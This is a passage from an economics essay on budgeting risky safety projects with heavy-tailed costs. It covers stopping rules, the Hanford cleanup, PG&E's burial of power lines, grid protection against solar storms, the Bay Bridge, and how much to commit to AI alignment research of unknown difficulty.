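| 2 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 1.9 | 13 |

Under a normal distribution, very large totals are so improbable that a project this far over its estimate must be almost finished. The same overrun under a power law is a sign that much more spending is to come, and if the index is 1 or less, the expected remaining cost is infinite.

These are averages, and the typical case is milder. With the IT index, half of the projects that have spent twice their estimate need no more than another 1.4 times the estimate to finish. The formula also uses no evidence about a project except the amount spent so far, so an engineer who can see that only the final tests remain should ignore it. It is more useful as a check on a sponsor who has already spent double the estimate and promises that the project is nearly done.

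Lognormal costs behave similarly. With the narrower interval, the hypothetical safety measure has an expected cost of $2.7 billion at the start. If it is still unfinished after $10 billion has been spent, the expected remaining cost is $11.5 billion. With the wider interval, the expected remaining cost rises from $50 billion to about $229 billion.

Having already spent $10 billion is no reason to spend more, which is why economists usually advise ignoring sunk costs (money that can't be recovered). But the amount spent is evidence about the amount still needed, and an authority that ignores this evidence will underestimate the cost of continuing whenever the tail is heavy.

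### When to stop

The authority should stop later than the point where the expected remaining cost first exceeds the benefit, because that expectation is calculated as if the authority will pay whatever it takes to finish, when it can still stop along the way. For a Pareto cost and a benefit V, the expected remaining cost exceeds the benefit once spending passes (a − 1)V.

A better test considers only the next dollar. If the project is unfinished after x dollars, the chance that one more dollar completes it is a / x. That dollar is worth spending as long as

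V × a / x > 1

so the authority should stop when spending reaches aV. With benefits of $20 billion and an index of 1.3, the first rule ends the project at $6 billion and the better rule at $26 billion. By then the expected remaining cost is $87 billion, more than four times the benefit. Stopping too early is a fairly cheap mistake here. If the minimum cost is $1 billion, it reduces the expected gain from $16.6 billion to $15.7 billion.

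Pindyck's model gives the same multiple of the benefit, V. With only technical uncertainty and no interest, the critical expected cost, above which the project isn't worth funding, is (1 + β²/2)V, where β measures the uncertainty. Total costs in the model have a power-law tail with index a = 1 + 2/β², so the critical cost equals V × a / (a − 1). This is 4.3 times the benefit at an index of 1.3 and about 1.5 times at NASA's index of 3.1.

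For lognormal costs, the best limit has to be found numerically. It is about $43 billion for the safety measure with the narrower interval and $10 billion for the one with the wider interval. The limit is lower with the wider interval because, once the measure has cost $10 billion, each further billion has less than a 5 percent chance of finishing it. The exact limit matters little in that case, since the expected gain falls only from $12.6 billion at the best limit to $12.2 billion at a limit of $20 billion.

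A limit also solves the problem of an infinite mean, because the authority pays the total cost or the limit C, whichever is smaller. For a Pareto cost with a minimum of 1 and an index other than 1, expected spending is

E[min(X, C)] = 1 + (C^(1 − a) − 1) / (1 − a)

With an index of 0.9, the mean is infinite without a limit. The table shows what happens with one.

| Limit | Expected spending | Chance of paying the limit and getting nothing | Expected spending per finished measure |
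|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 12.6 percent | 4.1 |
| 100 | 6.8 | 1.6 percent | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.2 percent | 11 |

The ceilings on the Pareto version of the safety measure had a similar effect, but those were guesses about the most a project could cost. Here the authority chooses the ceiling, but some of its money will buy nothing. With a limit of 10, failed measures account for about a third of expected spending. The last column suggests that an authority with many similar measures to choose from should give up on each one fairly early and try another.

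### Hanford

The US government made plutonium for nuclear weapons at the Hanford site in Washington State until the late 1980s. GAO's *Hanford Cleanup* describes what remains, including about 55 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks. In 2025 the Department of Energy estimated that finishing the cleanup would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion. It had already spent $65 billion, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE report says Hanford cleanup costs $72 billion above 2022 estimate*.

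The American Nuclear Society's *Cost to finish cleaning up Hanford site could exceed $589 billion* (2025) explains that the upper figure is a P80. It is only 1.6 times the lower figure, a narrow range given how much the estimate has changed. In January 2019 the department replaced its 2016 estimate of $107 billion with a range of $323 billion to $677 billion, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025). Between 2016 and 2025 the department kept paying for the cleanup while the lowest estimate of the cost to finish it more than tripled.

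Much of the remaining range depends on decisions not yet made. One is how to treat the low-activity waste, the mostly liquid part of the tank waste with little long-lived radioactivity. The department has planned to vitrify much of it, or seal it in glass, but could instead mix more of it into grout, a concrete-like material. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) cites an estimate of $1,081 a gallon for vitrifying waste at Hanford and $153 for grouting similar waste at the Savannah River site in South Carolina.

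Estimates of the possible saving at Hanford vary enormously:

| Source and year | Saving from grouting |
|---|---|
| Savannah River National Laboratory, 2019 | $18 billion to $34 billion |
| Department of Energy, 2020 | $73 billion to $210 billion |
| GAO, 2021 | $8 billion to $26 billion |
| Savannah River National Laboratory, 2023 | about $95 billion |

The largest estimated saving nearly equals the $225 billion gap between the low and high ends of the 2025 cost range. But it is an upper estimate, and the 2025 range may already include part of it. The Spokesman-Review, a local newspaper, links a $51 billion fall in the high end of the range since 2022 to an agreement on a more efficient way to treat the tank waste.

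Other decisions could raise the cost. Officials told GAO that treating contaminated soil as high-level waste could cost hundreds of billions of dollars if regulators made the department dig up large volumes of it. Removing 149 older tanks instead of filling them with grout would add $18 billion by the department's estimate and about $53 billion by one expert's. In a second report from March 2026, also titled *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), GAO found that the estimate for Hanford's tank waste had risen $68 billion since its 2022 report, to $177 billion. One reason was that a new order for emptying the tanks limited the number that crews could empty at once.

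Pindyck counts unpredictable regulation as input cost uncertainty, which is a reason to wait. Waiting doesn't suit Hanford, where Congress, the state and the department could settle many of the open questions themselves. Waiting for those questions to settle by chance would only prolong the cleanup. A planner facing such questions should draw a separate S-curve for each treatment method, because a single curve mixes the effects of bad luck with those of a decision not yet made.

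The department is already staging part of the work. Under a January 2025 agreement with the EPA and the state, it will empty 22 tanks by 2040, grout their low-activity waste and dispose of it elsewhere. It tested the process on about 2,000 gallons in 2025. Officials plan to choose the tanks in groups, finishing one group before starting the next.

Grouting the expected 24 million gallons of tank waste would cost $480 million to $1.1 billion, not counting transport and disposal. Some of the waste also contains organic chemicals that can stop grout from setting, and removing them could nearly triple the cost. Industry estimates of the share of waste affected run from 5 to 33 percent, and work on the first groups of tanks should narrow that range.

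Keeping the option to stop can deter companies from building new plants. The request for bids expects 24 million gallons but sets a minimum of only 1,200. Companies told GAO that without a guaranteed volume, they could not be sure of recovering their investment in a new grouting plant at Hanford, which the Savannah River laboratory estimated would cost $5 billion to $8.2 billion. Existing commercial plants could start immediately, and the department could stop using them without abandoning a plant built for the purpose.

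### Limits that nobody enforces

A spending limit is worth little if the authority gives way when the project reaches it. Suppose an authority promises to stop the safety measure with the wider interval at $20 billion, but there is a probability q that it will pay for completion anyway. The measure has a 14 percent chance of being unfinished at the limit, and finishing it from there would cost another $319 billion on average. In billions of dollars, the expected gain is

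12.2 − 42.5 × q

The measure is therefore worth starting only if q is below about 29 percent. The true threshold is probably higher, since an authority that continues past $20 billion may still stop before spending hundreds of billions.

Hanford shows how hard it can be to stop a project. The Department of Energy's large construction projects must pass five approvals, from agreeing on the need to starting operations. GAO recommended that the department pause work on a plant for vitrifying Hanford's most radioactive waste, which officials estimate could cost up to $14 billion to complete, until it had considered alternatives. The department refused, saying that a pause would conflict with its cleanup milestones in legally enforceable agreements.

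Even an authority willing to enforce a limit can't do so without a reliable estimate of the remaining cost, because it won't know how close the project is to reaching that limit. GAO found that headquarters and site officials gave different current estimates for 6 of 13 major cleanup activities. It had also reported in 2024 that the cleanup office didn't have to tell Congress when a site's estimate rose, however large the increase.

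### Low first bids

Staging can also reward sponsors for understating costs. Suppose a sponsor knows that a measure with benefits of $20 billion will cost $30 billion, but tells the authority it will cost $12 billion. Once the authority has spent the $12 billion, the sponsor reveals that finishing will take another $18 billion. Continuing is then the better choice, because $18 billion buys benefits of $20 billion, but the authority loses $10 billion on the measure as a whole.

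Comparing the remaining cost with the benefit at each stage can't prevent this. An independent forecast based on past projects would help, especially before the first stage, and so would keeping that stage small. The authority could also refuse to continue. It would give up a net gain of $2 billion on this measure, but the loss may be worthwhile if it deters other sponsors from doing the same.

Managers can also abandon too many projects when they and their funders have different information about costs. Pindyck cites a model by MacKie-Mason with this result, in which investors pay and managers decide whether to continue.

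### Measures that are worthless until complete

Many safety measures protect nobody until they are complete. Staging can still make sense for these measures, because the stopping rule is already based on unfinished work having no value. When the authority stops, it loses the money it has spent, but its average loss is lower than it would be with no limit.

The decision is harder when stopping halfway leaves people worse off, as it would if half of a telephone network's equipment had been torn out. If stopping does harm H, finishing the job both gains V and avoids H, so the spending limit rises from aV to a(V + H). With benefits of $20 billion, a tail index of 1.3 and harm of $10 billion, the limit rises from $26 billion to $39 billion. The authority should count that harm before work begins, when it can still avoid it by not starting.

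Stopping a project is less wasteful when its finished stages are useful on their own. Each Hanford tank that the department empties can no longer leak its contents, even if the department never reaches the next one, whereas a half-built vitrification plant treats no waste. Where stopping is a serious possibility, a design with useful stages may be worth choosing even if its expected total cost is somewhat higher.

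If no such design exists, the authority can pay for an engineering study first. Pindyck mentions this option but leaves it out of the model. Suppose a study could reveal the exact cost of the safety measure with the wider interval. The authority would build only if the cost was below $20 billion, and would gain $15.0 billion on average before paying for the study. If it learned the cost only by building, it would gain at most $12.6 billion on average, so it would be worth paying up to $2.4 billion for the study. A real study would be worth less, because some difficulties appear only once work has begun.

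## Hardening infrastructure against rare disasters

Hardening infrastructure means strengthening it so that a rare disaster does less damage. Three American examples have uncertain costs for different reasons. A Californian utility is burying power lines mile by mile, so it learns the cost per mile as it goes. The cost of protecting the national grid from solar storms is uncertain because engineers disagree about which parts need protection. The state could build the eastern half of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge only once, so it could not learn the cost by repeating the work.

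### Burying power lines in California

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) went bankrupt after its equipment was linked to several deadly wildfires. In 2021 it announced that it would bury 10,000 miles of line. T&D World's *PG&E Completes 1,000 Miles of Underground Powerlines to Reduce Wildfire Risk* reports that the cost fell from $4 million a mile at the start to $3.1 million in 2025. PG&E attributes the drop to local contractors, specialised machinery and smaller trenches. It also lists avoided tree-trimming among the savings, although that reduces maintenance costs rather than construction costs.

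Critics still cite a figure of $4 million, but as the cost of replacing one mile of overhead line. A buried line usually takes a longer route than the overhead line it replaces, and PG&E's standard conversion is 1.25 underground miles for each overhead mile. At $3.1 million an underground mile, replacing one overhead mile costs about $3.9 million, so the two sides roughly agree on the cost.

PG&E's next plan covers about 5,000 miles between 2028 and 2037, according to Claims Journal's *PG&E Files 10-Year Plan to Underground 5,000 Miles of Power Lines* (2026). At the 2025 unit cost that would take $15.5 billion. If the cost of each mile varied independently with a standard deviation of 50 percent, the total would have a standard deviation of only

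0.5 × 15.5 / √5,000 ≈ $0.11 billion

Repeated work has a thin tail for this reason. The larger risk is a change that affects every mile, such as a rise in wages. A return to $4 million a mile would add $4.5 billion, and pooling would not prevent it. But the regulator would notice this within the first few hundred miles and could shorten the programme.

PG&E should budget for burying power lines by multiplying the mean cost per mile by the number of miles, and revise the figure every year. A large reserve has little value because running short only leaves the last few miles above ground. If PG&E has buried the most dangerous lines first, those are also the miles where burial matters least.

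### Whether PG&E buried the right lines

Borden (2026), in *Prepared Testimony of Eric Borden*, examined PG&E's programme for The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group. PG&E had chosen 584 of its completed miles with the second version of its wildfire risk model. Only 75 of them were among the lines that carry the top 10 percent of the modelled risk, although that group contained about 600 miles, enough for the whole programme. Another 371 miles, or 64 percent, were in the bottom half.

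These percentages are shares of total risk, not of miles, which makes PG&E's record look worse than it is. By Borden's own figures, the riskiest fifth of line segments carries 70 percent of the risk in this model, so the bottom half of the risk is spread over more than 80 percent of the segments. PG&E has about 25,000 miles of overhead line in high-risk districts, and the 600 miles that carry a tenth of the risk are only 2.4 percent of that. Choosing lines at random would have put about 14 of the 584 miles in that group. PG&E chose five times as many, so it did favour dangerous lines, but far less than it could have.

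PG&E's later choices were better. Borden's firm, Synapse Energy Economics, summarized the testimony in *PG&E's Undergrounding Program Benefits Shareholders More Than It Reduces Wildfire Risk*, which puts 35 percent of the 192 miles chosen with the third version in the top group.

PG&E's risk models are a bigger worry. When California's wildfire safety office compared the second and third versions, it found no observable correlation between their risk scores. Burying lines takes years to plan, and more than two thirds of the miles completed from 2023 to 2026 relied on the second version. If the third is nearer the truth, PG&E has spent heavily on lines chosen by an outdated model. But the finding also weakens the criticism that PG&E didn't follow the second model faithfully, since doing so might not have protected people much better. PG&E knows the cost of burying a mile to within perhaps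 25%, but it knows much less about what burying a particular mile is worth.

### The cheaper alternative

PG&E can also leave a line overhead and harden it with insulated wires and stronger poles. Borden puts the cost at about $930,000 a mile. From 2020 to 2026, projects that only buried lines cost $1.9 billion and removed 4.5 percent of the wildfire risk, while projects that only hardened lines overhead cost $1.0 billion and removed 7.2 percent. Burying lines therefore cost about three times as much per percentage point of risk removed.

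PG&E replies that burial prevents 98 percent of ignitions on a line, compared with 67 percent for insulated wire. Whether the difference is worth paying for depends on the line. Let R be the expected wildfire loss, in millions of dollars, from leaving an overhead mile as it is. Burial is worth more than it costs when 0.98R exceeds 4, or R exceeds about 4.1. But it is better than overhead hardening only when

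0.98R − 4 > 0.67R − 0.93

which requires R to exceed about 9.9. For any mile with an expected loss between $4.1 million and $9.9 million, burial passes a cost-benefit test and is still the wrong choice.

This calculation leaves out that PG&E already cuts power in dangerous weather and uses sensitive settings that switch a line off within moments of a fault. Together with insulated wire, these measures prevent 97 percent of ignitions, almost as many as burial. But the calculation also leaves out the outages that the shutoffs and sensitive settings cause, which burial would largely avoid. Borden answers that batteries would be cheaper than burial. Spending $20,000 on each of the 505,000 households in the high-risk districts would cost $10.1 billion, compared with about $100 billion to bury every line there. The comparison is persuasive for households but leaves out businesses and public services.

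PG&E has a financial reason to prefer burial, since it earns a return of about 10 percent on the shareholders' money it invests. TURN has the opposite interest, as it represents the customers who pay. Borden would limit burial to the most dangerous lines, those that carry the top 30 percent of the risk. These cover about 2,800 overhead miles in the current model, compared with the roughly 4,000 that PG&E's plan would replace.

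### The dispute over benefit-cost ratios

A 2022 California law, Senate Bill 884, created a fast-track process for approving ten-year plans to bury power lines. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which decides what customers pay, drafted a method for weighing the plans' benefits against their costs. It dropped the method in December 2025 after the utilities objected, as Baustin (2025) reports in *California utilities score regulatory victory in wildfire resilience fight*. The CPUC asked the utilities to propose a method instead, which PG&E, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric did in *Joint Application of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2026).

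One argument is about maintenance. Buried lines need less of it, and the utilities want to subtract the savings from the cost of burial. Staff at the CPUC recommended adding them to the benefits. With benefits B, costs C and savings S, the two ratios are

utilities: B / (C − S)

staff: (B + S) / C

As long as the savings are smaller than the costs, both ratios exceed 1 only when benefits plus savings exceed costs. The choice of ratio therefore doesn't affect whether a project passes a simple cost-benefit test, but it can change how projects rank, and the utilities' ratio makes good projects look better. PG&E expects $117 billion of benefits from the ten-year plan and about $6 billion of avoided maintenance and tree-trimming. If the $6 billion is not already counted in the $117 billion and construction costs $15.5 billion, the utilities' ratio is 12.3 and the staff's is 7.9. The utilities'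 ratio also grows without limit as the savings approach the costs and turns negative beyond that point, so the staff's version is the better measure.

The cost in either formula may be too low. The state's ratepayer advocate, the Public Advocates Office (2026), wants it to count indirect costs and everything customers will pay over the life of the line, including the utility's return.

### Giving extreme fires extra weight

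The other argument matters more for the size of the programme. PG&E and San Diego Gas & Electric multiply the losses from very large fires before calculating the benefits of preventing them. The Public Advocates Office says PG&E's multiplier approaches 7.5 for the largest fires, while San Diego's has no upper limit and could easily exceed 20. The utilities want to use the weighted figures to choose projects and to report the unweighted figures alongside them.

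PG&E took the ratio of 7.5 from a catastrophe bond it issued in August 2018. Investors in such a bond lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so they demand a return well above the loss they expect. PG&E treats the ratio of that return to the expected loss as a market price for bearing extreme risk, and applies it to losses above $1 billion.

The Mussey Grade Road Alliance (2026), a residents' group, objects to this on several grounds. Investors had bought only nine wildfire bonds by late 2025, all for California. PG&E can no longer buy such cover because its customers now insure it directly and a state fund covers losses above $1 billion. The price therefore reflects what a few investors once demanded, not what customers would pay to avoid a large fire. San Diego's multiplier is flawed because it comes from research on aversion to accidents with many deaths, yet the company also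 applies it to financial losses.

PG&E also argues that its risk model may understate extreme fires. The model gives losses a power-law tail but cuts it off at $100 billion, five times the loss from the 2018 Camp Fire. This is a limitation, but its effect is too small to justify the multiplier. Even with a tail index of 1, where each tenfold range of losses adds the same amount to the expected loss, moving the cut-off to $1 trillion would add one range to the two already counted above $1 billion. That would raise the expected loss from those fires by 50 percent, while a multiplier of 7.5 raises it by 650 percent.

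That leaves risk aversion, which may well be reasonable. The Public Advocates Office accepts it in principle but wants the whole state to use one method, derived from expected utility theory, and to use unweighted ratios until that method exists. EPUC, a coalition of energy producers and users, also asks for unweighted ratios in the meantime.

PG&E would still have plenty to build. It told the Public Advocates Office that burial has an unweighted ratio above 1 on 10,634 overhead miles, more than twice what the ten-year plan would replace. But many of those miles may fall in the range where overhead hardening is better, and the multiplier matters most there. In the earlier calculation, a mile with an expected loss of $2 million didn't justify burial at all. If two thirds of that loss came from fires that PG&E counts 7.5 times, the weighted loss would be $10.7 million and burial would look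 better than every alternative.

The Mussey Grade Road Alliance adds that burying the wrong line is a more serious mistake than rejecting the right one, because nobody can recover the money spent, whereas the CPUC can approve a rejected project later. This is a good argument for starting with unweighted ratios, provided that PG&E hardens the rejected lines overhead in the meantime. Without that protection, a fire during the delay could do damage that is just as irreversible.

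By November 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission was considering a proposed decision that, according to PG&E, could significantly scale back the burying of power lines (CBS News, *Proposed SB 884 implementation would reduce undergrounding of powerlines, PG&E says*).

### Protecting the grid from solar storms

A severe solar storm disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and drives currents through long power lines. The currents enter and leave through the grounded connections of large transformers, which can overheat. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere causes similar slow currents, along with a much faster pulse that can destroy electronics. Utilities can protect transformers from the slow currents by fitting resistors or blocking devices, but protecting against the fast pulse also requires shielding control rooms and power stations.

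Published estimates of the cost of protecting the power grid range from tens of millions of dollars to billions. In 2008 a commission that advised Congress on electromagnetic pulses put the cost of switchable resistors for the most valuable transformers at $75 million to $150 million. It also proposed protected generators that could restart the grid after a total blackout, at about $12 million each for up to 150 sites. John Kappenman, an engineer and consultant who specialises in the hazard, put the cost of protecting transformers across the country at about $1 billion. Rival estimates for Maine alone were $12 million and $43 million.

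| What the estimate covers | Cost | Cost per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Resistors for the most valuable US transformers | $75 million to $150 million | $0.20 to $0.50 |
| Transformers across the US (Kappenman) | about $1 billion | $3 |
| Up to 150 protected restart generators | up to $1.8 billion | up to $5 |
| Maine, lower estimate | $12 million | $9 |
| Maine, higher estimate | $43 million | $32 |

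The same people produced the commission's two figures in the same year, but the figures differ at least twelvefold because they are prices for different things, not because one is more pessimistic. Maine's figures are high for its population partly because its northern position and underlying rock expose its grid to stronger currents than most states face.

The disagreement about scope is partly scientific. Kappenman expects a severe storm to destroy many transformers. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, concluded in 2019 that a nuclear pulse could black out a region but that its slow phase would damage few large transformers. By the institute's account, much less needs protection. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since consultants on the hazard gain from concern about it and utilities would have to install the protective equipment.

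A planner could put all these figures on a single S-curve, but the result would be misleading. Suppose there are two possible programmes, a narrow one with a median cost of $100 million and a broad one with a median of $1 billion, and that the planner thinks Congress is equally likely to choose either. Each has a lognormal cost with a σ of 0.5, which is typical of an ordinary project. The variance of the logarithm of cost then has two parts:

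within each programme: 0.5² = 0.25

between the programmes: (ln(10) / 2)² ≈ 1.33

Scope accounts for 84 percent of the total variance in log cost. The combined σ is about 1.26, close to the 1.40 of the hypothetical safety measure with its narrower interval, so the cost looks heavy-tailed. But once Congress has chosen a programme, P80 is only about 1.5 times the median. The mean of the combined curve is about $620 million, which is far more than the narrow programme needs but not enough for the broad one.

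Grid planners should therefore settle the scope first and draw a separate curve for each option, as with the treatment methods at Hanford. They can then use the newsvendor rule to set the budget for the chosen scope. Spending money on measuring ground currents and testing transformers would narrow the cost range far more than adding it to the reserve would.

Estimates of the damage help to choose the scope. A recent one puts the loss from a storm of the size expected once in 100 years at $1.22 billion a day. If protection lasts 30 years and the authority discounts future losses at 3 percent a year, preventing one day of that loss in each such storm is worth

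0.01 × 1.22 × 19.6 ≈ $0.24 billion

where 19.6 is the present value of $1 a year for 30 years. The $100 million programme would pay for itself by preventing about ten hours of disruption in each such storm, and Kappenman's $1 billion by preventing about four days. The narrow programme is easy to justify, even on this fairly modest loss estimate. The case for the broad one depends on how long the power would stay off, and so on how many transformers would fail, which is the question that divides the engineers.

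Older loss estimates made that question seem unimportant. In 2008, participants at a National Academies workshop heard an estimate, based on Kappenman's work, that an extreme storm would cost $1 trillion to $2 trillion in the first year. Losses of $1.22 billion a day would take more than two years to reach $1 trillion. The two figures are for different storms, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a planner who used the older one would approve any programme in the table.

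Engineers can install devices in stages, but they have to model the network before deciding where to begin, because a device that blocks the current at one transformer can push more of it through others nearby. An attack with a nuclear weapon has no historical frequency, so estimating the benefit of shielding against one requires guessing its probability.

### The Bay Bridge

In 1989 an earthquake brought down part of the upper deck of the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland. California decided in 1997 to replace the eastern span instead of strengthening it, and the legislature budgeted about $1.3 billion. The estimate rose to $2.6 billion in 2001 and about $5.5 billion in 2005. The new span opened in 2013 at a cost of about $6.4 billion, nearly five times the original budget.

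Some of the cost growth came from a change of scope. The legislature set the first budget before anyone had settled the design. The region then chose a single-tower suspension span with its main cable anchored to the deck itself, an unusual structure that was difficult to build and more expensive than a plain viaduct would have been.

The rest of the cost growth came from higher prices, market conditions and weak management. In 2004 the state received only one bid for the tower and its span, at about $1.4 billion, roughly twice what its engineers had expected. In a report that year, the state auditor linked the growth to higher steel and insurance costs and the complexity of the design. The auditor also criticised the transport department, Caltrans, for failing to update its estimates regularly or manage its risks systematically.

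The British uplifts for bridges and tunnels suggest what a larger budget would have changed. They date from 2020, so Californian officials could not have used them. The table applies the early-stage uplifts to the 1997 estimate and the final-stage uplifts to the others. The means are calculated by assuming that costs follow a lognormal distribution matching the P50 and P80 uplifts.

| Estimate | P50 budget | Mean budget | P80 budget | Final cost |
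|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997: $1.3 billion | $1.6 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.9 billion | $6.4 billion |
| 2001: $2.6 billion | $3.1 billion | $3.3 billion | $4.2 billion | $6.4 billion |
| 2005: $5.5 billion | $6.6 billion | $7.0 billion | $8.9 billion | $6.4 billion |

None of the three rules would have set a large enough budget in 1997 or 2001, but all of them would have in 2005. On the early-stage curve, the chance of a fivefold overrun is about 3 percent. The bridge may have been one of those rare cases, but the 1997 estimate was also made before anyone had designed the structure. Inflation over 16 years also explains part of the gap, because the figures are not adjusted for it.

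A P80 budget might still have helped in 2004. The state couldn't afford the only bid and let it lapse, and politicians argued for months over whether to drop the tower. After seeking new bids, the state signed a contract in 2006 for about $1.4 billion, almost the same price as the first bid. The delay of about two years saved nothing on that contract, and drivers spent those years on a span the state considered unsafe. A reserve of $1.6 billion, the gap between the 2001 estimate and its P80, would not have paid for the whole bridge, but it could have covered the excess on this contract and kept the work going while the legislature found the rest of the money.

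The first budget might have mattered more for the choice of design than for the decision to replace the span. Replacement would probably have looked worthwhile at $2.9 billion as well as at $1.3 billion, because the old span could have collapsed in the next earthquake. But a region that expected to pay more than twice the official estimate would have had a stronger reason to compare the tower with a viaduct.

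The newsvendor rule calls for budgeting a bridge like this at a high percentile of its estimated cost instead of the mean, because an unfinished span carries no traffic and every year of delay leaves people exposed. The owner should recalculate that budget from past projects when the design is chosen and again when the main bids arrive, because a P80 budget based on the 1997 estimate would have covered less than half of the bridge's cost.

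## Alignment programmes of unknown cost

Nobody has ever finished an alignment programme, so there are no final costs to learn from, whereas the cost of the new span of the Bay Bridge could be added up once it opened. Success is also harder to recognise than a finished bridge, because a method that works on today's AI systems may fail on more capable ones. The problem may even have no solution, however much is spent on it.

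OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows how far developers are from a reliable test of success. OpenAI argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) before they continue training it. Ideally they would write a safety case, the kind of structured argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

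If there is any chance that no sum is enough, the mean cost of solving the problem is infinite. If that chance is 10 percent, the percentiles below the 90th are still finite, but the P95 is infinite. Like Weitzman's infinite expected losses, an infinite mean cost is no guide to how much to spend. An estimate of how much each further dollar raises the probability of success is more useful.

### Past projects as a guide

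Very few cost estimates cover a whole programme. In a footnote to *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley suggest that AI safety and governance might cost the US government up to $10 billion over a decade. They don't claim that this spending would solve alignment.

If a planner used the $10 billion as an estimate anyway, the British uplifts for early-stage IT projects would give a median of $10 billion and a P80 of about $21 billion. The nuclear projects in the Swiss forecast would give a median of $17 billion and a P80 of $30 billion. Weapons programmes differ from IT projects mainly in the tail, since the lognormal distribution recommended for them has a finite mean and some distributions fitted to IT project data don't.

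All these projects had a design and an agreed test of completion when somebody estimated their cost. Basic research is more like an alignment programme, since both end with the answer to a question. But researchers rarely estimate the cost of an answer in advance. Unsolved problems also have no final cost, so a record of solved problems would leave out the hardest ones. Basic research therefore provides no uplift, and the uplifts from the other projects are probably far too low.

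### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to reason without a reference class. His *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, published by the Global Priorities Project, assigns each problem a difficulty D, the total spending needed to solve it. Spending less than D achieves nothing. The model is for one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test, it applies when no tenfold range of costs holds more than 30 percent of the probability.

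Uncertainty that wide has to be spread fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale. The simplest approximation is a log-uniform distribution, which gives every tenfold range the same probability. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is

ln(z / x) / ln(y / x)

and the chance that the next dollar solves the problem, judged before work begins, is

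1 / (z × ln(y / x))

Suppose an alignment programme could cost anything from $100 million to $1 trillion. That range covers four factors of ten, so each holds 25 percent of the probability and the example passes Cotton-Barratt's test. The median is $10 billion and P80 is about $158 billion. The mean is

(y − x) / ln(y / x) = 999.9 / 9.21 ≈ 109, or about $109 billion

which falls at the 76th percentile. About 90 percent of it comes from the cases that cost more than $100 billion.

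| Increase in total spending | Probability of success gained | Average cost of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million to $1 billion | 25 points | $36 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 25 points | $360 million |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 25 points | $3.6 billion |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 25 points | $36 billion |

If success is worth V and a funder must commit a single sum B in advance, the funder should increase B until another dollar adds only a dollar of expected value. That happens when V / (9.21 × B) = 1, so the best commitment is about V / 9.2. For a success worth $100 billion, it is $10.9 billion, which has a 51 percent chance of being enough. If success is worth less than about $2.5 billion, the funder should commit nothing, because any sum would lose money on average.

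A funder who can recognise success does better, because they can stop spending as soon as someone solves the problem. Under the stopping rule for staged projects, the spending limit for a success worth $100 billion rises to about $28 billion, and the expected gain rises from $40 billion to $47 billion. A reliable test of whether an AI system is aligned would therefore be worth about $7 billion in this example, even if it did nothing to solve the problem.

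### When no sum may be enough

The model assumes that the problem can be solved. In the comments on the post, Cotton-Barratt accounts for the possibility that it can't by multiplying the value of the work by the probability p that a solution exists. The best single commitment is then pV / 9.2. The last column of the table again assumes that success is worth $100 billion.

| Chance that no sum is enough | Median | P80 | Mean | Best single commitment |
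|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | $10 billion | $158 billion | $109 billion | $10.9 billion |
| 10 percent | $17 billion | $359 billion | infinite | $9.8 billion |
| 50 percent | $1 trillion | none | infinite | $5.4 billion |

A 10 percent chance that the task is impossible makes the mean cost infinite and more than doubles P80, but it lowers the right commitment by only a tenth. Anyone budgeting by the mean or P80 would greatly overreact to that chance.

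Failure is also evidence that the problem can't be solved. If the chance of impossibility starts at 10 percent, it rises to 31 percent after $100 billion of unsuccessful work. Cotton-Barratt thinks a funder hardly needs to model this, since the current best estimate is enough to decide what to do now. That is right for a single commitment, but a funder who releases money in stages should update the estimate at each stage.

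### How much the log-uniform assumption matters

Both ends of the range are guesses, and the mean depends heavily on the upper one. Raising the upper end from $1 trillion to $10 trillion increases the mean from $109 billion to $869 billion and P80 from $158 billion to $1 trillion. The best commitment falls only from V / 9.2 to V / 11.5, because it depends on the logarithm of the upper end.

Cotton-Barratt leaves open how much a lognormal would change the results. A lognormal with the same median and spread of the logarithm (a σ of 2.66) would have a mean of about $343 billion. But between $1 billion and $100 billion, the increase in the chance of success from an extra dollar would be at most 5 percent smaller and at most 38 percent larger than in the log-uniform example, so the choice of curve makes little difference there. It matters more near the ends of the log-uniform range. At $100 million,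 an extra dollar would add less than a third as much to the chance of success as in the log-uniform example.

The lower end of the range is probably wrong already, because funders have spent far more than $100 million on AI safety without solving alignment. If a programme has spent $1 billion without success, the remaining range is $1 billion to $1 trillion. The median cost rises to $32 billion, and each further tenfold increase in spending adds 33 percentage points to the probability of success instead of 25.

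This tail is much heavier than that of IT projects. After $10 billion of unsuccessful work, spending another 1 percent has about a 0.2 percent chance of succeeding. Under a power law with the IT index of 1.3, the chance would be 1.3 percent.

Part of the cost may also be predictable. If every solution needs, say, $20 billion of routine engineering, spending less has no chance of success, and the first two rows of the spending table are wrong.

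The least realistic assumption is that spending below D achieves nothing. Partial progress on alignment can prevent some accidents even if the general problem stays unsolved, and Cotton-Barratt accepts that all-or-nothing success isn't always a good model. Cotton-Barratt (2015, *Part 4*) also predicts logarithmic returns for fields made up of many separate problems, citing drug approvals and the history of research. Alignment may well be such a field, in which case early spending is safer than the simple model suggests. But if one subproblem contains nearly all the difficulty, solving the others will help only a little.

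### How much to spend

The formula for the best commitment depends on the value of success. Two published models estimate that value using the standard figure American agencies place on preventing a death, without counting future generations.

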